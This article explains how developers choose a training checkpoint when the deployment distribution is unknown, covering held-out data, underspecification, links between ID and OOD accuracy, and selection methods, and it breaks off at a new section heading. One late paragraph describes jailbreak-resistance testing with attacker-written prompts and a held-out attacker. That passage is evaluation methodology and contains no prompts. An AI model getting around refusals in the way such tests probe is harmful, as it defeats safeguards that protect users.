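# Choosing which training checkpoint to deploy when the deployment distribution is unknown

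## Checkpoints, held-out data and the unknown deployment distribution

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which brings the model's output on a batch of examples a little closer to what the developer wants. The training program periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let a long run resume after a crash, but each one is also a complete working model that the developer could deploy. A training run therefore produces many models, and the developer normally releases one.

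Checkpoint selection means choosing which training checkpoint to deploy. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert tells students that developers make this choice using benchmark scores, which are scores on standard sets of test questions. Those scores come from data the developer already has, and the questions users ask later may be quite different.

### Where the candidates come from

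Most candidates are checkpoints from different steps of the same training run. Each run of Pythia, a family of small open language models made for research, lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one before any training, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, then one every thousand steps. Shorter runs produce fewer. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved a checkpoint every 25 steps while training language models on mathematics and commonsense questions, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst, so the choice can matter, though some of a gap like that is luck. Developers don't always choose the last checkpoint. The fine-tuning run described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reached iteration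 2,665, but the developers started the next stage of training from iteration 2,400.

A developer can also rerun the same recipe with another random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia at five model sizes, with ten seeds for each, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, apart from two unstable runs out of fifty, but answers to individual questions were less consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5.

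Developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before a run, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these choices in unusual detail for a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one training stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, the team tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

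The training data can vary too, and the choice of data already depends on what the model is for. Ettinger and colleagues tested five candidate data mixtures for the middle part of training, plus two deliberately lopsided ones. The mixture heavy in mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences, while the mixture heavy in general question answering scored 27.5 and 78.1. Their final mixture scored 57.3 and 77.4, a sensible compromise for a general assistant. A developer whose users needed only mathematics might have preferred the mathematics-heavy mixture.

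A modern language model is trained in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict general text, supervised fine-tuning has it imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check. Each later stage starts from a checkpoint of the stage before, so developers select checkpoints several times before they consider a release. A poor choice between stages can make the next stage fail. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that started from checkpoints saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the fine-tuning data. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints eventually collapsed.

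The candidate set is all the models a developer picks from, across training steps, random seeds, settings, data mixtures and training stages. It may include models that no single run produced, because developers sometimes average the weights of several checkpoints.

### Training, validation and test data

A model's score on its training set, the examples it learns from, is a poor guide to its quality because training fits the weights to those examples. Developers therefore hold out some data. They use a validation set to compare candidate checkpoints. They also keep a sealed test set, which nobody looks at until the developers have chosen a checkpoint.

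The third set is necessary because the second no longer gives a fair score once it has been used to choose a checkpoint. If a developer scores 240 checkpoints and keeps the highest, that checkpoint is probably good, but it probably also got lucky on those particular questions. Its score therefore probably overstates how good it is, and a fair estimate requires questions that weren't used to choose it.

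*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned an agent to play ALFWorld, a collection of text games about household chores. The researchers used 15 data recipes and saved 16 checkpoints in each run. Each checkpoint played each of 96 validation games eight times. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run and reported its result on 134 other games that were not used to choose it.

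Test data is harder to keep held out in a large project. Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks and did not run their base model (the model before fine-tuning) on them until after its release. But they used one of the four, BIG-Bench Hard, in the suite that ranked their fine-tuned checkpoints, so it was validation data for those later models. Readers can at least discover this overlap. As Lambert points out, most laboratories do not disclose which public benchmarks they used to guide development and which they held out, and outsiders cannot check.

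If the validation examples are a random sample from some source, the model's average score on them estimates its expected score on that source, and more examples make the estimate more precise. But even if the examples are perfectly sealed, the score carries no information about any other source unless the developer is prepared to assume some relation between the two sources.

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is one identifiable source, such as a hospital, a camera or a language. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets to measure how much ID and OOD scores differ. In one of them, a model detects tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and on 70.3% of images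 from a new hospital. Ten times as many validation images from the original hospitals would have made the first figure more precise, but would not have measured accuracy at the new hospital.

Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops in performance, and they list other real changes of source that caused no appreciable drop. Their figures therefore show that large drops can happen but are little guide to how often. A drop can also arise because the new data are harder for any model. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count where the crop grows densely. To test whether difficulty explained the drops, they trained comparison models on a mixture that included data from the new source, wherever they had enough of it. Those models did well on the new source, so difficulty alone did not explain the drops in those datasets.

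Choosing a checkpoint requires only a ranking, so if every candidate loses 20 points in deployment, the best one is still the best. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work on how benchmarks behave, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings often do. When researchers retrained well-known image-recognition designs from scratch on a dataset built to be as unlike the original benchmark as possible, the designs ranked in the same order. But those were different designs, whereas candidate checkpoints are closely related and often only a point or two apart, so it takes much less to reorder them.

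### How deployment can differ

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that the model encounters after release. Formally, it is a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer to it. It combines P(x), how often each input occurs, with P(y | x), which answer is right for a given input. The developer wants the candidate checkpoint with the lowest expected error on this distribution but can measure errors only on a different one.

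The deployment distribution may not exist yet, and releasing the model can change it. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender who learns from a model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, everyone applies in Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment.

The model may receive **new kinds of input** that were absent from training. The new hospital is one example, and a cat detector trained on photographs and then used on cartoons is another. Cartoon cats are still labelled as cats, so P(y | x) has not changed. But the validation set contains no cartoons, and checkpoints with identical scores on photographs may perform very differently on them.

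Deployment may bring a new mix of familiar inputs, where every kind of input appeared in training but the proportions change. For example, a disease becomes more common, or a service built for one country becomes popular in another. An average score hides this risk. On another WILDS dataset, a model that flags toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time on the group where it did worst. The comments were grouped by the demographic identities they mention and by whether they were toxic.

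A change in the mix of inputs can also reverse the ranking of two checkpoints, even when the validation set is a good sample of the training source. Suppose checkpoint A answers 95% of English questions and 60% of Hindi questions correctly, while checkpoint B answers 90% and 85%. On a validation set that is 90% English and 10% Hindi, A leads by 91.5% to 89.5%. If deployment traffic is half Hindi, B leads by 87.5% to 77.5%. B is ahead whenever Hindi makes up more than one sixth of the traffic.

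In **concept shift**, the right answer for the same input changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct translation of a soft drink order depends on where the customer lives. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over the years. Concept shift is the hardest kind of change to guard against. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which compares methods for estimating how common each class is in new data, points out that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and labels.

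Real deployments combine all of these. When a chat model is released in a new country, users will write in unfamiliar slang and ask more questions about local law than its training data contained, and some of the old questions will have different correct answers.

### What the developer knows at the time of choice

How well a developer can prepare depends on what data from deployment are available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts learning problems similarly, by whether the learner has labelled examples, unlabelled inputs or no data from deployment.

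A developer who has labelled deployment data (real inputs with their correct answers) can score every candidate directly. For example, a hospital might have its own pathologists label a few hundred slides before it buys a tumour detector. Researchers who compare training methods treat selection on the target data as a kind of cheating, because the methods are meant to work without it. But for a developer with a product to release, this data is the best information available. It goes out of date, though, and a new product with no users has none.

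Unlabelled deployment inputs are easier to get, often from logs of an earlier version of the product. They show the mix of inputs, so counting the languages in the logs would settle the choice between A and B above. When the differences are less obvious, the developer can train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and use its output to estimate how much more common each input is in deployment. An input three times as common then counts three times as much. *Environment and Distribution Shift* presents this reweighting as a correction to training, but it also works for a validation score. The held-out data must overlap with the deployment data, because reweighting can't account for cartoons, for example, if the held-out data contains none.

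A related method works when only the frequency of each answer has changed. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and in a new clinic it flags 26% of all patients. If p is the share of the clinic's patients who are sick, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. The developer can work this out without any confirmed diagnoses from the clinic.

Reweighting assumes that the right answer to each input stays fixed, while the method in the clinic example assumes that the typical appearance of each class does. Unlabelled inputs cannot fully test either assumption. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" is relabelled "dog". The pictures alone would not reveal that change.

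Often the developer has neither labels nor inputs from deployment, so only an assumption can connect the validation score to deployment performance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three selection methods, each based on a different assumption about how training and test data relate. They argue that a training method is incomplete without a selection method, and that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. A developer who simply picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss also assumes that deployment will resemble the training source closely enough to keep the checkpoints in the same order.

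### One model and its saved copies

The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, is a convenient example. Its pretraining alone ran to step 1,413,814, according to the list of checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) covers 16 checkpoints from the later stages: one from the end of supervised fine-tuning, one from the end of a stage that trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, 13 saved between steps 50 and 1,375 of reinforcement learning, and the released model.

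In Ettinger and colleagues' results, the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning scores one to three points higher than the released one on a mathematics competition, a coding test, obscure factual questions and graduate-level science questions, though some of these margins may be noise. The released checkpoint is far better at following precise instructions, scoring 88.2 against 75.9. That is probably a good trade for most people, but someone who mainly wants trivia answered might do slightly better with the earlier checkpoint.

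The team had some evidence about what people ask. Its test suite for base models draws on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and at the fine-tuning stages the staff also asked the leading checkpoints a set of informal "vibe-test" questions before choosing. But the WildChat conversations came from users of another system. Anyone can download the released weights and run them privately, and the institute receives no record of what they ask.

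## Why checkpoints with equal validation scores can behave differently

A developer who cannot observe deployment usually chooses a checkpoint by its validation score, but several checkpoints often have almost the same score. These checkpoints make about the same number of errors on data like the training data. They may still make different errors, or use different cues to reach the same answers, and these differences can matter a lot on other data.

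### Many models fit the same data

Suppose that nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels stand on sand. One model could learn the shapes of the animals, while another could learn that anything on green grass is a cow. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses this mistake to explain spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Both models would do well on held-out photographs from the same source, because those contain hardly any cows on sand.

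*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 per day can come from β = 0.5 per day with D = 5 days, or from β = 0.4 with D = 10. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and about 40% with the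 second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the task. An example of such a conflict is a skin-cancer model that came to rely on ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may reflect information that isn't otherwise visible in the picture, so the most accurate model for that training source has to use it. Every well-trained model would then share the flaw, and a developer could avoid it only by accepting a lower validation score. When the problem is underspecification, one of the top-scoring models may already behave well elsewhere, and the developer could deploy it without accepting a lower score if there were some way to recognise it.

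### Retraining with a new seed

To see how much these hidden differences matter, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then ran stress tests, which change the images in a chosen way, on both groups. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

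| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Networks trained with different random seeds had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread between ResNet-50 networks was about twenty times as large on pixelated ones. Networks with slightly higher accuracy on ordinary photographs weren't reliably better on the altered images. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test, and the seed made little difference to ResNet-50 on changed brightness or unusual settings.

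The medical case used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers fine-tuned it ten times with different random starting values and tested it on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The ten models differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some of this could be due to chance, because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in spread was still significant after the researchers allowed for sample size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). In two of the models they compared, the predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but the models differed clearly on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above some probability would therefore refer different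 people depending on which model it used.

They ran a similar test on ten models that classify skin conditions and found weaker evidence. Accuracy on one skin type varied between the models by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but they examined four skin types and call the result exploratory.

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from genetics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates of each other in the training population, and each model used a different set of representatives. All 1,000 models had similar accuracy on held-out British participants. That accuracy was almost useless for choosing a model for non-British participants, because the rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

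### Language models

Language models with similar validation scores can also behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how strongly they linked professions to a gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

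*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether a good result on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test set predicts a good result on another. Most studies of this kind use only one such set. In experiments with a more recent model, OLMo2, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the paper finds no clear trend after controlling for in-distribution performance, and scores on some pairs of test sets are negatively correlated. So a developer who breaks a tie between checkpoints with one OOD test may pick the checkpoint that does worse on a different one.

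If several checkpoints all score 100% on the ID validation set, that score cannot show which is best. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, for tasks that combine text and images. A reward model trained on the POVID dataset was right on 100% of held-out POVID examples but on only 47.8% in some OOD tests, which is worse than guessing.

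### Why no selection rule always works

If the deployment distribution can be anything, no rule that uses only source data, meaning data from the domains the developer trained on, can guarantee picking the most accurate checkpoint, however cleverly it uses the validation data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* for any finite set of checkpoints in which at least two give different answers to some input.

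The proof uses two possible deployments, A and B, in which users send only x. Checkpoint A's answer is right in deployment A, and checkpoint B's answer is right in deployment B. The best checkpoints for each deployment are all those that give its right answer. No checkpoint is best for both, because each gives only one answer to x. The source data are identical in the two cases, so the rule makes the same choice in both, and that choice must be wrong in at least one.

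Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of picking from A's group and from B's group add up to at most 1. The rule therefore succeeds no more than half the time in at least one of the deployments.

The proof uses deployments where users send the same input forever, which is unrealistic, and it lets the right answer to x change between deployments. A milder version of the result holds for two checkpoints even if right answers never change. Suppose A and B get the same number of validation examples right, but not the same examples. Then A gets some examples right that B gets wrong, and B gets some right that A gets wrong. Which checkpoint is better then depends on the mix of inputs in deployment, as with the English and Hindi questions.

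The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible deployment, but a rule can still work well if deployment differs from training in limited ways. Liu and colleagues give one condition under which the source ranking carries over. They write a checkpoint's performance in deployment as

deployment performance = ψ(source performance) + ε,

where ψ is an increasing function shared by all the checkpoints and ε is a remainder specific to each one. The order of two checkpoints stays the same if the gap between their ψ values is larger than the biggest difference between any two remainders. Suppose a point of source accuracy is worth a point in deployment, and the remainders differ by at most two points. A checkpoint with a five-point lead will then stay ahead, but one with a half-point lead may not. The developer can't measure the remainders without deployment data, so the condition explains when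 source rankings work but can't certify a particular choice.

Their experiments suggest that the remainders dominate when scores are close. They trained 540 image classifiers on three benchmarks, saved 51 checkpoints from each run, and tested every checkpoint on a domain left out of training. Among checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy in their run, the rank correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the new domain averaged −0.05, 0.14 and 0.07 on the three benchmarks. Each run's correlation is very noisy because it comes from a handful of checkpoints, but the averages cover 306 runs and are still close to zero.

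Other information in the source data may distinguish checkpoints with nearly equal validation scores. Liu and colleagues rank these checkpoints by the quality of their predicted probabilities, and *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) uses the geometry of the model's internal representations.

### Do ID and OOD accuracy rise together?

The theorem would have little practical importance if the source ranking usually carried over to other distributions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

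On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite-image models tested on later years and scored on their worst region. It was lower for wildlife photographs from new cameras, at 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

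Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every pass through the training data. On several datasets, longer training moved a network along the same line as all the other networks. This is the best evidence for choosing a checkpoint by its ID score, because it compares checkpoints from the same run.

However, a close fit across very different models is little help in ranking models that are nearly tied. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained. If the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, they typically fall about 1.5 points from the line. That hardly matters when comparing a 60% model with a 90% model, but it can easily reverse the order of two checkpoints half a point apart. Miller and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations that Liu and colleagues found among close candidates.

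The line also failed to fit some datasets. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from WILDS, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained from different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy as the number of passes varied. The ID differences were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features.

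Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falling as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises because of how those studies chose their models. When Teney and colleagues put all ten groups on one plot and kept only models trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as an earlier large study had reported.

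Training only the last layer is unusual, but Teney and colleagues also trained standard networks on five more datasets and found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and on a dataset that changes over time, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy in a run was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy. The researchers say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

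### Whether the benchmarks favour a rising line

The cows and camels example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a model that uses only the animal's shape is 90% accurate on every distribution, and the background is the usual one for the animal in 95% of training photographs. A model that uses the background on a random fifth of photographs and shape on the rest is 91% accurate in-distribution.

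Which model does better in deployment depends on how often the background still matches. If it matches 92% of the time, the mixed model gets 90.4% and beats the shape model both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). If it matches only 30% of the time, the mixed model falls to 78%, so it is one point better than the shape model ID but twelve points worse OOD. Relying more on the background raises ID accuracy in both cases, but it raises OOD accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second. Teney and colleagues give a similar argument for a linear model.

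A benchmark that changes the background too little will therefore show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy, even if the models rely on a dangerous shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this objection to existing benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They work out conditions under which a shift can properly test reliance on spurious correlations, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Because most leading benchmarks do have one, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot show whether a method for removing spurious correlations is useful.

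That is a good reason not to treat the rising line as proof of robustness. The line may still hold for ordinary deployments, many of which may also leave the shortcuts intact. Miller and colleagues found rising lines even on the satellite and wildlife datasets from WILDS, which have large drops in performance.

An average can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard out-of-distribution test sets for such groups. They found large ones, sometimes more than half of the test set, with correlations between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the group as low as −0.9. In chest X-rays, models that were better overall were worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or problems in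 the lining of the lungs. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high.

Searching for examples that fit a falling pattern will tend to turn up some by chance, so the size of these correlations is weak evidence on its own. It matters more that the groups are large and, as with the X-ray patients, medically recognisable. A hospital that treats mainly such patients could get worse results by choosing the model with the best average performance.

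Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can make the correlation negative too. They also prove a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier under such conditions.

The trade-off also appears in models that combine vision and language. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them on data with increasing shares of questions that contain misleading visual cues. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on new kinds of misleading cue and less accurate on ordinary questions. A developer who validated only on ordinary questions would have preferred the versions that were least accurate on questions with misleading cues.

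### When to trust the best ID score

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest ID score is sound when the candidates' scores are several points apart and deployment is likely to preserve the patterns the models learned. A half-trained checkpoint will usually be worse than a finished one everywhere, and the ID score is an easy way to rule it out.

When candidates are within about half a point of each other, the ID score is a poor tie-breaker, though using it does little harm unless better evidence is available. On PACS, one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, the checkpoint with the best source accuracy averaged 80.7% on the new domain, while a random choice among those within half a point would have averaged 80.4%. The developer can therefore use other evidence to choose between such candidates with almost no loss of ID accuracy.

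Choosing the checkpoint with the best in-distribution (ID) score is risky when the training data contain a shortcut that is likely to fail in deployment, such as a hospital's particular way of staining tissue. The checkpoint that relies most on the shortcut may then have the best ID score. More data from the same source would probably not help because, as Teney and colleagues point out, a larger sample has the same biases.

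A developer who keeps only the checkpoint with the highest ID score may never notice that a deleted checkpoint had better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise a study for the same kind of selection. It tuned every method for the best ID score, which left only models that were 98–99% accurate in-distribution, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The discarded models could have shown one. Keeping some earlier checkpoints with slightly lower ID scores, and testing them on data from other sources, would show whether the top scorer was the best choice.

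## Building held-out sets that stand in for deployment

A developer who tests candidates on data from other sources has to choose those sources, and any choice is a guess about deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such guesses untestable assumptions, because no one can check them in advance. But the developer can still work out the assumptions behind each held-out set and build several sets with different ones.

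### What each way of holding out data assumes

Suppose a company has labelled tissue slides from hospitals A, B and C and wants to sell a tumour detector to hospital D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three selection methods it could use.

In **training-domain validation**, the company sets aside some slides from each of A, B and C, pools them, and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that D's slides are similar to the pooled ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theoretical result that a classifier's error on a new domain is at most its error on the training domains plus a measure of how different the new domain is. The company can use the pooled slides to estimate the error on the training domains, but not how different D is.

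In **leave-one-domain-out cross-validation**, the company trains three models, each on two of the hospitals A, B and C, and tests each model on the hospital left out. It repeats this for every combination of settings and keeps the combination with the best average result. This assumes that A, B, C and D are random draws from a larger population of hospitals, and that the company cares about average performance across that population. The average is taken over only three draws, even if each hospital supplied thousands of slides.

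This method only chooses training settings. To get a finished model, the company must retrain with the winning settings on slides from all three hospitals, which leaves no hospital for testing the result. The company also has to plan for this method before training starts, because it can't apply the method to checkpoints already trained on slides from A, B and C.

With a **test-domain validation set**, the company uses labelled slides from D to choose a checkpoint. This assumes only that the slides are typical of D and will stay typical. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this method an oracle. In their experiments, they limited it to 20 evaluations on the new domain per search, one for the final checkpoint of each combination of settings. Its scores can therefore be too high, because it uses data from the new domain, or too low, because it considers fewer candidates.

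### How much the selection method matters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare the three methods. The first version covers nine training algorithms and seven image datasets, with each dataset divided into several domains. They held out each domain from training in turn. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

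The table shows accuracy on the unseen domains for two of the algorithms. Plain training minimises the average error on all the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. These features are meant to work in a new domain too.

| Selection method | Plain training, all seven datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
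|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM appears no better than plain training when researchers use training-domain validation, but almost 12 points better when they use the oracle.

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits, which the model must sort into two classes. The digits are coloured so that colour matches the class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that looks only at shape can reach about 75% accuracy.

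Nearly all of IRM's advantage under the oracle comes from the reversed-colour domain, where IRM scored 65.2% and plain training 30.0%. Under training-domain validation both scored about 10%, the score a model gets by following colour, so the selection method mattered more here than the training algorithm. Both selection methods chose from the same searches, which means the IRM searches did produce networks that mostly ignored colour. Training-domain validation did not select them because networks that followed colour scored higher on the validation data.

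Leaving one domain out did even worse on this dataset, probably because there are so few domains. When the unseen domain is the one where colour matches 90% of the time, the method trains on the 80% domain and tests on the reversed one, and vice versa. A model that learns to use colour from either domain fails badly on the other, while a model that has learned almost nothing scores 50% by guessing, so the method favours settings that learn almost nothing. Plain training scored 46.0% on that unseen domain, compared with 72.7% under training-domain validation.

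The differences are much smaller without Colored MNIST. Across the other six datasets, plain training averages 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% when leaving one domain out, and 70.7% with the oracle. Most of the oracle's remaining advantage comes from Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each domain is a different camera location. The oracle scored 52.7% on it, and training-domain validation scored 47.2%. A park that labelled some photographs from its own cameras might gain about five points by choosing better among models it already had.

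Some training methods are hard to use without data from deployment. IRM and similar methods often start with a weak penalty on features that don't transfer and increase it sharply at some step. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2021) notes that there is no well-founded way to choose that step without a representative test set.

### Using one new domain to choose and another to test

A developer that uses one new domain to choose a checkpoint needs another new domain for a fair final test. WILDS, a collection of datasets by Koh and colleagues, separates the two. Its tumour dataset contains image patches from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data and an in-distribution validation set, the fourth supplies an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set, and the fifth supplies the OOD test set. Koh and colleagues chose settings by their score on the fourth hospital's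 data and reported the result on the fifth's.

One new hospital is a poor guide to how the next one will differ. Accuracy was 93.2% at the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. A developer who had tested only on the fourth would have expected a drop of about 8 points at a new hospital, but the drop at the fifth was 23 points. The fifth is probably a harder case than most, because Koh and colleagues deliberately used the most visually distinctive hospital for the final test. The 93.2% may also be optimistic for new patients at the training hospitals, because the in-distribution patches come from the same slides as the training patches.

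### Held-out benchmarks for language models

Language models have no ready-made domains such as hospitals, so developers usually treat each benchmark as a domain and hold out some benchmarks entirely. For the Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues used 43 tasks to guide development and held out four other benchmarks. Tülu 3, a set of fine-tuning recipes from the same institute in 2024, had already separated its tests into a development suite and an unseen suite.

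The Olmo 3 team held out MMLU Pro (exam questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), LBPP (programming) and DM Math (school mathematics). The development tasks cover similar skills, so the four benchmarks mainly test whether the team has tuned its model to particular sets of questions. They are much weaker evidence of whether the model can handle kinds of request that appear in neither the development tasks nor the held-out benchmarks.

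*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo 3 with a model of similar size and a different internal design. The new model scored higher in all five areas of the development suite. On the four held-out benchmarks, it scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU Pro and 1.2 higher on BIG-Bench Hard, but 0.9 lower on LBPP and 0.2 lower on DM Math. Its lead on exam questions therefore held up on unseen questions, but its 1.5-point lead in programming did not, although differences this small may be noise.

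For their development suite, Ettinger and colleagues grouped tasks that test similar abilities and averaged the scores within each group. They used more questions for tasks with noisy scores and removed some of those tasks. This makes small differences between models easier to see, but if no remaining task tests a skill, that skill no longer affects which checkpoint they choose, even if users need it.

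Developers can also hold out a source of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This is similar to leaving out one hospital. OpenAI also built some tests after training finished, so they could not have influenced it. These precautions make the tests less familiar to the model, but they don't make the prompts more like what ordinary users write.

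### Replaying past conversations

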